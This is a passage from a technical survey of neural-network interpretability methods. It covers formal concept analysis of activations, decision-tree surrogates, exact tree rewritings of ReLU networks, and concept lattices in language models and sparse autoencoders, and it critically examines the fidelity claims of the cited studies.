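| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| MobileNetV1 | ReLU | 0.575 | 0.036 |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

Of the 16 networks with ReLU units, 12 had a fidelity below 0.04, and the best reached 0.567. The eight EfficientNets use Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU that can go slightly below zero, and their fidelity rose steadily with size, from 0.758 to 0.957.

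No two of the 1,000 classes had the same signs in any of the 24 networks, so the failure must come from comparing the classes with the images. A likely reason is that most of these networks average each ReLU unit's output over the whole picture before the last step. The average is zero only if the unit is off everywhere, so with a threshold at zero, nearly every neuron would count as positive for nearly every image. The images would then have almost the same signs and go to the same few classes. The two ReLU networks with the highest fidelity, VGG16 and VGG19, don't average this way.

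Experiments on a smaller task support this explanation. Fruits-360 contains photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. Hanika and Hirth trained ten networks on it for each combination of four activation functions and six sizes of last hidden layer. Tanh units, which squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1, gave the clearest separation between positive and negative values and the highest fidelity, according to FCA-Research's code repository for the project, *Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks*. In the table, "linear" means that the unit passes on its sum unchanged.

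| Activation function | Fidelity after thresholds: 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons | Network accuracy: 16 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 94.3% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| ReLU | 79.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Swish | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| Linear | 55.5% | 68.3% | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.5% |

Before thresholding, fidelity was at least 98.3% in every setting. ReLU did much better here than on ImageNet. In these networks, its activations split about 55 to 45 around the threshold, so their signs still distinguished images.

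The linear units also divided almost exactly in half, yet they have the lowest fidelity, so an even division does not guarantee high fidelity. Linear activations of 0.1 and 5 both become "positive", and the difference in size is lost. Tanh pushes large values close to 1 or −1, so the sign preserves most of the information.

Someone who wants a faithful lattice may therefore have to choose the network's activation function to suit it. With 16 neurons, a Tanh network is about three percentage points less accurate than a ReLU network. With 512 neurons it is no less accurate, but the lattice would be far larger.

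### Trees trained on signs

Hanika and Hirth also fitted decision trees to the views of five fruit networks with Tanh units. One was a baseline network, and the other four reused layers pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares the trees' fidelity with that of the nearest-class rule.

| Network | Nearest class, numbers | Nearest class, signs | Tree, numbers | Tree, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.017 | 0.879 |
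| VGG16 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.018 | 0.977 |
| ResNet50 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.957 |
| Inception v3 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.988 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.007 | 0.934 |

The trees are good surrogates when they use the signs but barely better than guessing when they use the numbers. Random guessing among 131 classes would be right about 0.8% of the time.

Numerical activations contain all the information in their signs, so any structure that appears after thresholding is also present in the numbers. A tree on numerical activations can test whether a value is above zero, so it can copy any tree on signs split by split. Feature-Guided Analysis also found precise tree rules in numerical activations.

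The gap more likely comes from how the trees were trained. Suppose each tree learned from the class view, which has one row of weights per class. It would place its thresholds between those weights, for example at 0.45 to separate apple from plum on neuron 1 in the small example. But the values at test time are activations, which have a different scale, and Tanh pushes many of them close to 1 or −1. The tree would therefore put a plum image with an activation of 0.9 on the apple side. Scaling reduces both weights and activations to signs, so a tree trained on one could work on the other. This would produce the pattern in the table, so the gap is not good evidence that trees need yes-or-no inputs, though this explanation is inferred from the scores.

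Other researchers have deliberately fitted trees to a network's numerical features. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán place a tree on top of convolutional layers. Each node of the tree compares a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold, instead of testing one feature at a time. In earlier experiments on networks for digits and for ImageNet, trees of this kind were highly accurate. By altering the features that the trees picked out, the experimenters could also make the network predict a chosen class or avoid it. These interventions, like those on OthelloGPT, are stronger evidence than fidelity.

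Even the good trees in the table are not easy to read. Each question tests the sign of an unnamed neuron. A tree that can return any of 131 classes needs at least 131 leaves and 130 questions, and its longest path has at least eight questions.

### A lattice too large to draw

The signs also give a lattice for each of the five fruit networks. These lattices have between 126,487 and 134,100 formal concepts with 16 neurons, and between 3.2 and 3.8 million with 32. Leaving out the negative columns makes them about twenty times smaller, but the lattices for 16 neurons still have more than 5,000 formal concepts, too many for a readable diagram.

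Hanika and Hirth treat the size of the lattice as an upper limit on the number of concepts a network has learned. This limit is not very informative. Choosing each sign by coin toss in a table of 131 classes and 16 neurons gives a lattice with about 139,000 formal concepts on average, and the lattices of the trained networks are only 3 to 9% smaller. Their size mostly reflects the coding, which gives every row a cross in exactly half of the columns, as in the dense case from the random data of Endres and colleagues.

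A smaller count includes only the formal concepts whose extents are not intersections of other extents. There is at most one of these for each column, so at most 32 for a layer of 16 neurons. The extents of all other concepts are intersections of these. In this sense, the large lattice holds the same information as the table of signs, which has 131 rows of 16 plus or minus signs, but arranges it so that groups and their order are visible.

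Hanika and Hirth draw only the part of the lattice that covers four similar fruits: a red apple, a Pink Lady apple, a plum and a cherry. They use only the positive columns. A heat map shows how many formal concepts contain each pair of fruits, and a small diagram shows how these concepts are ordered. A reader can see which fruits share the most groups and which neurons the fruits in each group have in common.

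They chose these fruits because the signs did not always distinguish them. A cherry and the plum have identical signs in Inception v3, as do the red apple and the Pink Lady in EfficientNet-B0. No tree or lattice built on these signs can separate such a pair, even if the network can. The numerical view does distinguish them, and both networks classify more than 98% of test images correctly. So when two fruits share every formal concept, the thresholds have failed to separate them, but the network may still do so. Checking the original weights would show whether the network treats the fruits almost alike or whether the difference was lost during scaling.

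### Giving the neurons names

A reader still can't learn anything about fruit from a formal concept such as "positive on neuron 4, negative on neuron 9". Hanika and Hirth therefore add background knowledge in a second formal context, which has the same 131 classes as rows but columns that people understand. Some columns describe a fruit's appearance, such as its shape and colour. Others give its botanical classification, taken from the German and English Wikipedia.

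Each column in either context picks out a set of classes. A neuron and a human attribute match if their sets of classes are similar enough. For example, if the classes with a positive weight on neuron 4 included nearly all the round fruits and few others, "round" would be a reasonable name for its positive column. Matching need not be transitive, because a set of classes can overlap heavily with two others that have little in common.

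Single columns rarely match so neatly, so Hanika and Hirth use subgroup discovery. This technique searches through combinations of conditions for those under which some target is unusually common. The search can run in both directions. It can describe a neuron by human attributes, or a human attribute by neurons. They give an example of each:

- Fruits that are not brown, not stained, not orange and not star-shaped have the negative attribute of neuron 13.
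- Fruits with the negative attributes of neurons 13, 14 and 9 are orange, with a confidence of about 0.54.

Confidence is the share of matching cases for which the rule is right. The second rule is wrong for almost half the fruits it covers, so it is not an implication. The two rules also show why a neuron's name can mislead. From the first, one might call the negative side of neuron 13 "not orange", but in the second, the same attribute is one of three signs that a fruit is orange. The attribute evidently applies to fruits of both kinds and indicates colour only in combination with others.

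Hanika and Hirth conclude that such descriptions range from adequate to very good. Descriptions of a botanical group by human attributes are the best. They include few wrong fruits but miss some of the right ones. This good match is less surprising than a match with neurons, because both the groups and the attributes come from what people already know about fruit.

A confidence of 0.54 is hard to judge without knowing how many fruits are orange and how many rules the search considered. With 16 neurons, there are 4,480 ways to pick three neurons and a sign for each, and an average combination covers about 16 of the 131 classes. If a fifth of the classes were orange, several of these combinations would exceed a confidence of 0.5 by chance alone, but if only a few were orange, 0.54 would be much harder to reach by chance. Shuffling the colours among the fruits and running the search again could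 test whether chance explains the result.

Such an explanation is more faithful about how a neuron affects the answer than about what the neuron responds to. The effect on the answer is causal and exact. If neuron 13 becomes more active, the network calculates lower totals for all classes with a negative weight on it. The neuron's name is based only on a statistical match across classes, and the method doesn't examine what in a picture activates the neuron. A neuron that matches "not star-shaped" could be responding to a texture that most fruits without a star shape have in common. Testing what activates a neuron would require changing the pictures, for example by recolouring an orange and measuring the three neurons' activity.

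The background knowledge also limits the vocabulary. If a neuron responds to the shine on a fruit's skin and there is no column for shine, the search can return only the nearest substitute. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, use a much larger vocabulary, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They reason logically over this hierarchy to name hidden neurons in a network that recognises scenes, such as streets and kitchens. The names come from images that activate a neuron, not from the output weights, so this method covers the step that Hanika and Hirth's leaves out.

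Dalal and colleagues argue that most researchers who name neurons check recall but neglect precision. A neuron that is active whenever a picture contains sky may also be active for pictures of rivers and skyscrapers without any sky, which makes its activity poor evidence of sky. They expect this to be common, because a network can spread information over groups of neurons that each respond to several things. They therefore give each name an error margin, which indicates how likely it is that a picture that activates the neuron fits the name. They checked the margins statistically against data from an experiment with Amazon Mechanical Turk participants.

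A method that is easy to inspect does not always produce the clearest names. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the logical reasoning with GPT-4, a language model whose workings are opaque, people found the resulting names easier to understand, though names written by humans were better still.

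## Exact rewritings of small ReLU networks as trees and as formal concepts

One can rewrite a ReLU network as a decision tree that gives the same output on every input, whereas TREPAN's trees only approximate a network and Hanika and Hirth's thresholds keep only the sign of each activation. The exact trees are rarely readable, so researchers have looked for ways to simplify them. Schmitt starts from the same property of ReLU networks but derives formal concepts and logical formulas.

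### One formula for each activation pattern

For all inputs with the same activation pattern, we can delete the ReLU units that are off and treat the rest as plain sums. A weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum, so the network reduces to one linear formula for each activation pattern.

A tree can find the pattern by asking about one unit after another. The counting network from the two-of-three example calculates max(0, a + b + c − 1) − max(0, a + b + c − 2). This is its tree:

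```
a + b + c > 1?
|-- no:  output 0
|-- yes: a + b + c > 2?
         |-- no:  output a + b + c − 1
         |-- yes: output 1
```

The tree is also exact for fractional inputs. If a is 0.9 and b and c are both 0.4, the tree and the network both output 0.7. Three leaves are enough because any sum above 2 is also above 1, which rules out one of the four activation patterns that two units could have.

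The pair-checking network gives the same two-of-three outputs, but its exact tree is different. The tree tests whether a + b, a + c and b + c exceed 1, because the network's units calculate those sums.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes the conversion for deeper networks. Let x be the input, and W₀ and W₁ the tables of weights for the first two layers. Let A be a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer unit that is on, and zeros everywhere else. The second layer's sums are then W₁AW₀x, which are again weighted sums of the original inputs. A depends on the earlier answers in the tree, so each branch has its own version of the second-layer questions. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree and the network produce the same output for any input.

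*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) works through a network with two units in one hidden layer and three in the next. Five units can have up to 2⁵ = 32 activation patterns, so the tree has up to 32 leaves and 31 internal nodes. Each of the three later units needs four versions of its question, one for each combination of answers about the two earlier units, so a reader has 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 different questions to understand.

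The conversion also works for convolutional and recurrent networks, but only if each unit's activation function is piecewise linear. Aytekin acknowledges that with a smooth function such as tanh, even a single unit would need infinitely many branches.

### Faithful but hard to read

In a small experiment, Aytekin trained a network to compute x² for numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. It had two hidden layers of two units each. These were leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative sum by 0.3 instead of turning it into zero, so their function still has two straight pieces. The exact tree has 16 leaves, but no input can reach most of them. For example, no number is both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five leaves remain after removing the impossible ones:

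| Input x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This explanation is exact and useful. Aytekin points out that the pieces aren't symmetric around zero, although x² is, and that the network becomes inaccurate for large numbers. At x = 5, the last formula gives 14.5 instead of 25. The table also shows an output of about −0.2 near x = 0.11, although a square can't be negative.

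The questions are this simple only because the network has one input. Another of Aytekin's networks sorts points in a plane into two crescents, and the first question in its tree is whether −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 is greater than zero. Researchers call a tree with such questions oblique. In a plane, one can still draw each question as a straight line. For a 28 × 28 image of a digit, each question would involve a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels, and so would the formula at each leaf. The tree is faithful to the network because it is made from the network's weights, but it therefore keeps the weights that made the network hard to understand.

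The number of branches is another obstacle. Aytekin notes that 64 first-layer units allow 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, present the same relationship as an advantage of networks, since M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. When a network has few inputs, most of the 2⁶⁴ branches are impossible. Each first-layer unit divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With ten inputs, however, the maximum is about 184 billion.

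Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT, saves time and memory by building only the branches that the data reach, so the tree no longer covers every possible input. They think the trees may still be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate how important each input feature is. Where they knew the correct importance values, their method reproduced them and common methods such as LIME did not. They caution that researchers define importance in different ways, so such a comparison can favour the researchers' own definition. Importance values also give much less information than a tree, because they don't show which features have to occur together.

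### Leaving out weak connections

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, simplify the network's calculation by leaving out connections that contribute little. For a given input, their method runs the network and works backwards from the answer. It keeps a connection into a neuron only if that connection supplies at least a certain share of the neuron's total input and exceeds a minimum size. The input neurons that remain connected to the answer form a decision path. The method repeats this for other selected inputs and merges the paths into a tree.

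The tree may not match the network, even though the paper's title uses the word "equivalent". Suppose one input adds 1.0 to a neuron's total and ten others add 0.12 each. If the required share is 10%, the path includes only the first input, although the other ten supply more than half of the total of 2.2. Users of Seidel and Borghoff's software can raise the cutoffs to get clearer paths, but this lowers the accuracy. Seidel and Borghoff did not measure fidelity, and suggest doing so in future work.

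### The gap between decisions and scores

Ordinary trees are easier to read than oblique ones because each question concerns one feature and each leaf gives a fixed answer. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, finds that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can match an ordinary tree's decisions much more easily than its scores.

A ReLU network's output can't jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, as an ordinary tree's score does. It has to climb along a slope, and a steeper slope requires larger weights. Kumar measures this with a quantity called Radon total variation, which for a network with one input essentially adds up the changes in slope. A climb from 0 to 1 over a width of w has a slope of 1/w, so the slope changes by 1/w at the bottom and again at the top, for a total of 2/w. This total grows without limit as w shrinks. Kumar proves that the total variation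 of a tree is infinite for any number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer and a limit on the total size of its weights therefore can't come arbitrarily close to the tree's scores.

Smoothing the tree by replacing each jump with a ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves the total variation infinite once the tree uses two features. Blurring the whole tree with a bell curve makes the total variation finite, but Kumar's upper bound then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

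To match only the decisions, Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 inside a box-shaped region and falls below 1 outside it. With the threshold at 1, this score gives exactly the tree's decisions, and its total variation is finite. Two classifiers can agree on every decision and still have very different scores. In experiments with a five-dimensional box, changing only the threshold could substantially improve a trained network's match with the box. As a rough measure of complexity, Kumar uses half the sum of the squared weights, which rose from 24 for a network with 8 hidden units to 375 for one with 256.

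### The cost of checking a rule

One could also extract a few short rules and check that they always hold, instead of rewriting the whole network. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) considers rules of the form "if the input meets these conditions, the output meets those". The conditions can involve single features, weighted sums or m-of-n tests. Checking whether such a rule holds for every possible input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

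Checking a rule can be hard because the number of activation patterns can double with every ReLU unit. To refute a rule, one has to find an input that meets its conditions but gets the wrong output. Within one activation pattern the network is linear, so standard methods can quickly find such an input or show that there is none. A network with five ReLU units has at most 32 patterns, which are easy to check, but one with 100 units can have about 10³⁰.

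It is also hard to check whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it determines the output for every input. Wurm proves that a finite set of these rules can have both properties only if the network's output is constant. A rule can restrict the output to a value or a range, but it can't express how the output varies with the input. So wherever the output rises gradually, a slightly different network can satisfy the same rules.

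This limit applies to exact numerical outputs. A finite set of rules can still determine the class for every input, because an exact tree has a finite number of paths. The tree can also reproduce the numerical output, because its leaves contain formulas that refer to the input. Wurm's rules don't allow such formulas.

### Schmitt's method: from weights to bits

Schmitt's method applies to small networks with one layer of ReLU units and otherwise only linear layers. A partition cell is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern, and each cell has its own linear formula.

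Each attribute has a value between 0 and 1, the degree to which some property holds. The network and the formula both take products of these values, called minterms, as inputs, with one minterm for each combination of properties. Two attributes, x₁ and x₂, give four minterms, which always add up to 1. In Schmitt's example, object A has the values 0.8 and 0.1, object B has 0.5 and 0.6, and both are in the same cell.

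| Combination | Minterm | Object A | Object B | Network's weight | Two-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 0.18 | 0.20 | −8 | 0 |
| only x₂ | (1 − x₁)x₂ | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| only x₁ | x₁(1 − x₂) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 6 | 3 |
| both | x₁x₂ | 0.08 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying each minterm by the network's weight and adding the results gives a score of 3.1 for A and 1.1 for B. The threshold is 2, so A gets "yes" and B gets "no".

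So far, the rewriting is exact. Schmitt then reduces each weight to a small number of bits. With two bits, a weight can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The method rescales the weights so that −8 becomes 0 and 6 becomes just under 4, then drops the fractions. It rescales the threshold in the same way and subtracts 0.5 to compensate for the average loss from dropping fractions. The new threshold is 2.36. A now scores 2.38, which is above it, and B scores 2.1, which is below it, so both decisions stay the same.

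Object A is still classified as "yes", but losing the fractions reduces its margin above the threshold from 0.31 to 0.02 on the new scale. A slightly different object in the same cell, with the values 0.75 and 0.1, would change class. The network gives it a score of 2.475 ("yes"), but its rewritten score is 2.25 ("no").

Using more bits makes such changes less likely. For these weights, Schmitt's error bound limits the shift in a score to 1.75 on the original scale with two bits and to about 0.05 with seven.

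### Three-way formal concepts and logic trees

In binary, the weight 3 uses both the 1-bit and the 2-bit, while the weight 2 uses only the 2-bit. Schmitt records this in a three-dimensional table, with a cross wherever a certain bit is set for a certain minterm in a certain partition cell. For the single cell in the example, the table is flat:

| Bit | neither | only x₂ | only x₁ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
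| 1-bit | | × | × | |
| 2-bit | | × | × | × |

Triadic Concept Analysis extends FCA to three-dimensional tables. A triadic concept is a box of crosses that cannot be enlarged by adding another partition cell, minterm or bit. The example has two triadic concepts. One contains "only x₂" and "only x₁" with both bits, and the other contains all three combinations that have crosses, with the 2-bit.

These boxes overlap, so using both would count some crosses twice. The method therefore selects the triadic concept with the largest total weight, deletes its crosses and starts again. Here the two boxes tie with a total weight of 6. Schmitt selects the one with both bits, which leaves a single cross under "both", with a weight of 2.

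An ordinary tree learner then turns each selected set of minterms into a logic tree. The example produces two logic trees:

- exactly one of x₁ and x₂, with a weight of 3
- both x₁ and x₂, with a weight of 2

Each object follows every path of a logic tree to some degree, unlike in an ordinary decision tree, and the method adds up the degrees of paths that lead to the same result. Object A has "exactly one" to a degree of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and "both" to a degree of 0.08. Its score is 3 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38, as before.

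The logic trees are much easier to understand than the original four weights, but they treat "only x₁" and "only x₂" alike, even though the network gives "only x₁" twice the weight of "only x₂".

The earlier paper *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells* (Schmitt, 2024) derived a separate formula for each bit in each partition cell, which would mean up to 35 formulas for five cells and seven bits. A triadic concept can combine several cells or bits when the same minterms have crosses in all of them, so one logic tree can replace several formulas.

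### Predicting who gives blood

Schmitt tested the method on data from a blood transfusion service. The task was to predict whether a person would donate, based on four attributes: months since their last donation, months since their first donation, number of donations and total blood given. The data covered 356 people, half of whom donated. Four attributes have 16 minterms, so the network had 16 inputs. It also had five ReLU units and one output.

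The network was right for 74% of people, both before and after its weights were reduced to seven bits. Five of the 32 possible partition cells contained 305 of the 356 people, and Schmitt interpreted only these five. Schmitt counts all 356 people as training data and reports no results for a separate test group.

Schmitt calculated the average effect of each attribute on the minterm weights in each cell. Some effects changed sign between cells, which a single importance value for the whole network would not show. A long time since the last donation had an effect of −0.101 in one cell and +0.081 in another. The number of donations had effects of +0.095 and −0.119 in the same two cells.

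Schmitt concludes from the equal accuracy that the error from reducing the weights is small enough. But two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different decisions. If both figures refer to all 356 people, each version misclassifies roughly 93 of them. Fidelity is 100% if these are the same people, but only 48% if the two groups don't overlap, because the versions then disagree on 186 people.

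Such a large disagreement is unlikely, because using seven bits can shift a score by at most about 1/256 of the range of the weights. People near the threshold could still change class. Settling the question would require a count of how many people get the same answer from both versions, which Schmitt does not report.

### Which formulas matter

The rewritten network contains many triadic concepts, so Schmitt tries several ways of choosing the best ones. The three with the most total weight hold 38% of the weight in the rewritten network, but each alone is right for only 52% to 55% of the people in its cells. Selecting by accuracy gives four triadic concepts that cover all five cells, and each is right for 70% to 72% of the people in its cells. Schmitt infers that four are enough to approximate the network's accuracy.

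They may still explain the network poorly, because selecting by accuracy favors agreement with the true labels rather than influence on the network's score. One of the four covers a single cell of 33 people and has 0.4% of the total weight. Even if only a fifth of the total weight belongs to that cell, most of what determines the score there must come from something else.

The most readable of the four is a single combination of conditions: a recent last donation, many donations, a large total amount of blood donated and a short time since the first donation. It is right for 70% of the 180 people in its confusion matrix and never wrongly predicts a donation, but it identifies only 9% of the donors. These figures imply that about 59 of the 180 people were donors, so always predicting "no donation" would have been right for 67%.

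Schmitt finds the logic trees for two of the others hard to interpret and examines their individual paths instead. The tree for the cell of 33 people has six paths, and Schmitt singles out two because each is right for 72% of the people. But about two thirds of the people in that cell are donors, so always answering "yes" would be right nearly as often. One of these paths hardly separates donors from the rest, with an average degree of 0.025 among donors and 0.023 among the others.

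The wording of this path is also misleading. It describes people whose last donation was long ago, whose first was recent, and who have donated many times but given little blood in total. Anyone who has donated many times has given a lot of blood, so taken literally, the description fits nobody. The path still has a value for everyone because the attributes are degrees. If f is the degree of "many donations" and the amount of blood has the same scale, the conditions on donations and blood together contribute f(1 − f). This product is largest when f is 0.5, so the path favours people with a medium number of donations.

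The logic trees also don't explain why a person belongs to a particular cell. Finding the right trees for someone still requires calculating the five ReLU units' weighted sums of 16 minterms, and this part of the network's decision is as hard to read as before.

Schmitt assumes a network trained on minterms, but one could also rewrite a network that takes the attributes directly as one that takes minterms, without changing its output, provided that it has a single ReLU layer and attributes between 0 and 1. This works because each attribute is the sum of the minterms that include it. In the two-attribute example, x₁ equals "only x₁" plus "both". The number of attributes limits the method more, because each additional attribute doubles the number of minterms, so ten attributes need 1,024 inputs and twenty need more than a million.

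## Concept lattices found inside language models

Schmitt's method starts from a few named attributes, such as the number of blood donations, but a language model has no named attributes. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of unnamed numbers. To build a formal context from a language model, researchers use words or tokens as the objects. The attributes are either directions among the vectors or units that a second network learns.

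### Directions as attributes

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model represents high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out to make this idea precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) turns these directions into the columns of a formal context.

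Suppose v is the vector of a word and d is the direction for "can fly". The dot product v · d, which sums the numbers in v weighted by those in d, measures how far the word lies along that direction. The word gets a cross for "can fly" if v · d reaches a threshold τ. The threshold defines a flat boundary, and the words with the attribute lie in the half-space on one side of it. Words with several attributes lie where the half-spaces for those attributes overlap.

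Xiong illustrates this with six animals:

| Animal | fly | hunt | swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | × | | |
| Wolf | | × | |
| Fish | | | × |
| Frog | | | × |
| Eagle | × | × | |
| Snake | | × | × |

The table has seven formal concepts, including one at the bottom with all three attributes and no animals. The eagle's formal concept, {fly, hunt}, lies below both {fly} and {hunt}. The earlier paper *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents a category such as "animal" as a flat-sided shape among the vectors. Xiong objects that this approach defines a category only by its members and leaves out the attributes they share.

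Xiong's main theorem allows for unclear cases by giving each word a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

degree = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(v · d − τ)))

Here α controls how sharply the degree rises around the threshold. One then picks a confidence level δ and enters a cross wherever the degree is at least δ. According to the theorem, the formal concepts of the resulting table form a lattice for any δ.

Xiong acknowledges in the proof that this is a standard result of FCA once the table is fixed. The choice of δ only moves the threshold from τ to τ + ln(δ/(1 − δ))/α. Every yes-or-no table has a concept lattice, including one made from random directions in an untrained network, so the theorem can't show that language models organise knowledge in any special way. Evidence of that has to come from a match between the model's vectors and a hierarchy people already know.

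### Testing the directions against WordNet

For that hierarchy, Xiong used WordNet, a database that links English terms by "is a" relations, such as "an eagle is a bird". The five domains tested ranged in size from events, with 1,009 terms, to plants, with 7,704. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o, another language model, to generate between 60 and 184 for each domain, such as "has fur" and "lays eggs", and to assign them to terms.

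Xiong took each term's vector from a model's last hidden layer and averaged it over synonyms, such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". An attribute's direction runs roughly from the average vector of the terms without the attribute to the average of those with it, corrected for how much the vectors vary. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average positions along this direction.

The first test checked whether the directions predict GPT-4o's crosses, and the second whether they recover WordNet's "is a" links. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The "averages" method is a simpler baseline that uses only average vectors.

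| Domain | Crosses: random | Crosses: averages | Crosses: directions | Links: random | Links: averages | Links: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

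Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, except that Mistral's directions scored 57.1% on links between plants, below the 60.5% of the averages. Among Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did only slightly better on physical things but much better on events and cognition.

The first test measures agreement between two language models, so a mistake that both make counts as a success. The second test uses links that people made, but Xiong fitted the directions to GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o labels every kind of bird as having feathers, its labels already contain part of the hierarchy. Predicting the links from GPT-4o's labels alone would show how much the model's vectors add.

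The link scores are also too low to rebuild WordNet. For food, the random baseline has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. Always giving the same answer would produce these scores if half the test pairs were true links and the scores were averaged over both answers. True links are much rarer in WordNet, which directly links only 2,628 of the about 6.3 million ordered pairs formed by the 2,506 food terms. If 10% of the unlinked pairs passed the test, there would be more than 600,000 false links.

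In FCA, a term lies below another if it has all of the other's attributes. Xiong scores this gradually. If a and b are two terms' values for an attribute, the score for "A is a B" is

Σ φ(b) σ(a) / Σ φ(b)

where σ turns a into a degree between 0 and 1, and φ(b) = ln(1 + e^b) gives more weight to attributes that B has. But Xiong first scales each term's list of values to length 1, so with 100 attributes a typical value is only 0.1 or −0.1. The weights are then about 0.74 for an attribute that B has and 0.64 for one that it lacks, a difference of roughly 15%. The score can still pick up similarity between two terms, but it barely checks for B's particular attributes.

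Xiong also tested the join and the meet, the closest formal concepts above and below a pair. Across 200 pairs per domain, the method ranked WordNet's answers higher than two baselines did. However, the two formulas appear to be swapped. The meet of "bird" and "predator" should be "bird of prey", which flies like a bird and hunts like a predator, so the formula for the meet should take the larger of the two values for each attribute. Xiong's formula for the meet takes the smaller value, and the formula for the join takes the larger.

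The examples do not look much like set operations either. For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", the top terms include "pony" and "stallion", neither of which is a zebra. For the join of "sparrow" and "robin", the top terms include "beak" and "chirp", which are related words but not categories that contain both birds.

In 2025, Xiong and Steffen Staab connected FCA to masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. The newer tests extend this work to models that predict the next token. They give good evidence that simple directions can recover many attributes, and weaker evidence for a hierarchy.

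### Sparse autoencoders and the closure of a human concept

Xiong's method can find only attributes that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own units from a language model's vectors. It is a second network that turns each vector x into the activations a of a larger set of units, and then uses them to rebuild the vector:

a = Act(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most activations at zero. A ReLU autoencoder keeps them at zero by penalizing the total activation, and a Top-K autoencoder does so by keeping only the K largest values. The aim is for each unit to respond to one thing, since a language model's own neurons often respond to several. *Position* (2025) calls a unit an interpretable feature if its values correspond to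 the presence or absence of a single concept.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these units as the columns of a formal context. The rows are inputs, and an input gets a cross under each unit that it activates. A human concept is a set of inputs, such as all tokens that start with b.

Applying the two derivation operators to this set of tokens gives its closure, which contains every token that activates all the units the set's tokens share. If the closure of "starts with b" also contains "getBean", no combination of active units covers all the b words without also covering "getBean".

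On real data, this exact version rarely works. Hardly any unit is active on every token with a given letter, and if none is, the closure is the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept a unit if it is active on at least 70% of the tokens. The resulting set is then too small, because it includes only tokens on which all accepted units are active. Suppose a concept has five tokens and three accepted units. One unit is active on all five tokens, and the other two are active on four each. If those two miss different tokens, all three units are active together on only three of the five. In the test below, this method lost the original letter in 84% of cases with Top-K autoencoders and 99% with ReLU autoencoders.

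They therefore use only the accepted unit that is active on the fewest tokens, and the set of those tokens is the concept's node. Each node is still the extent of a formal concept, but with the 70% rule, FCA no longer guarantees that a narrower human concept has a lower node than a broader one. Experiments are needed to check whether this order holds.

### Letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues tested 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The autoencoders had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units and differed in how many could be active at once. The objects were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, and the first human concepts were the 26 letters a token can start with.

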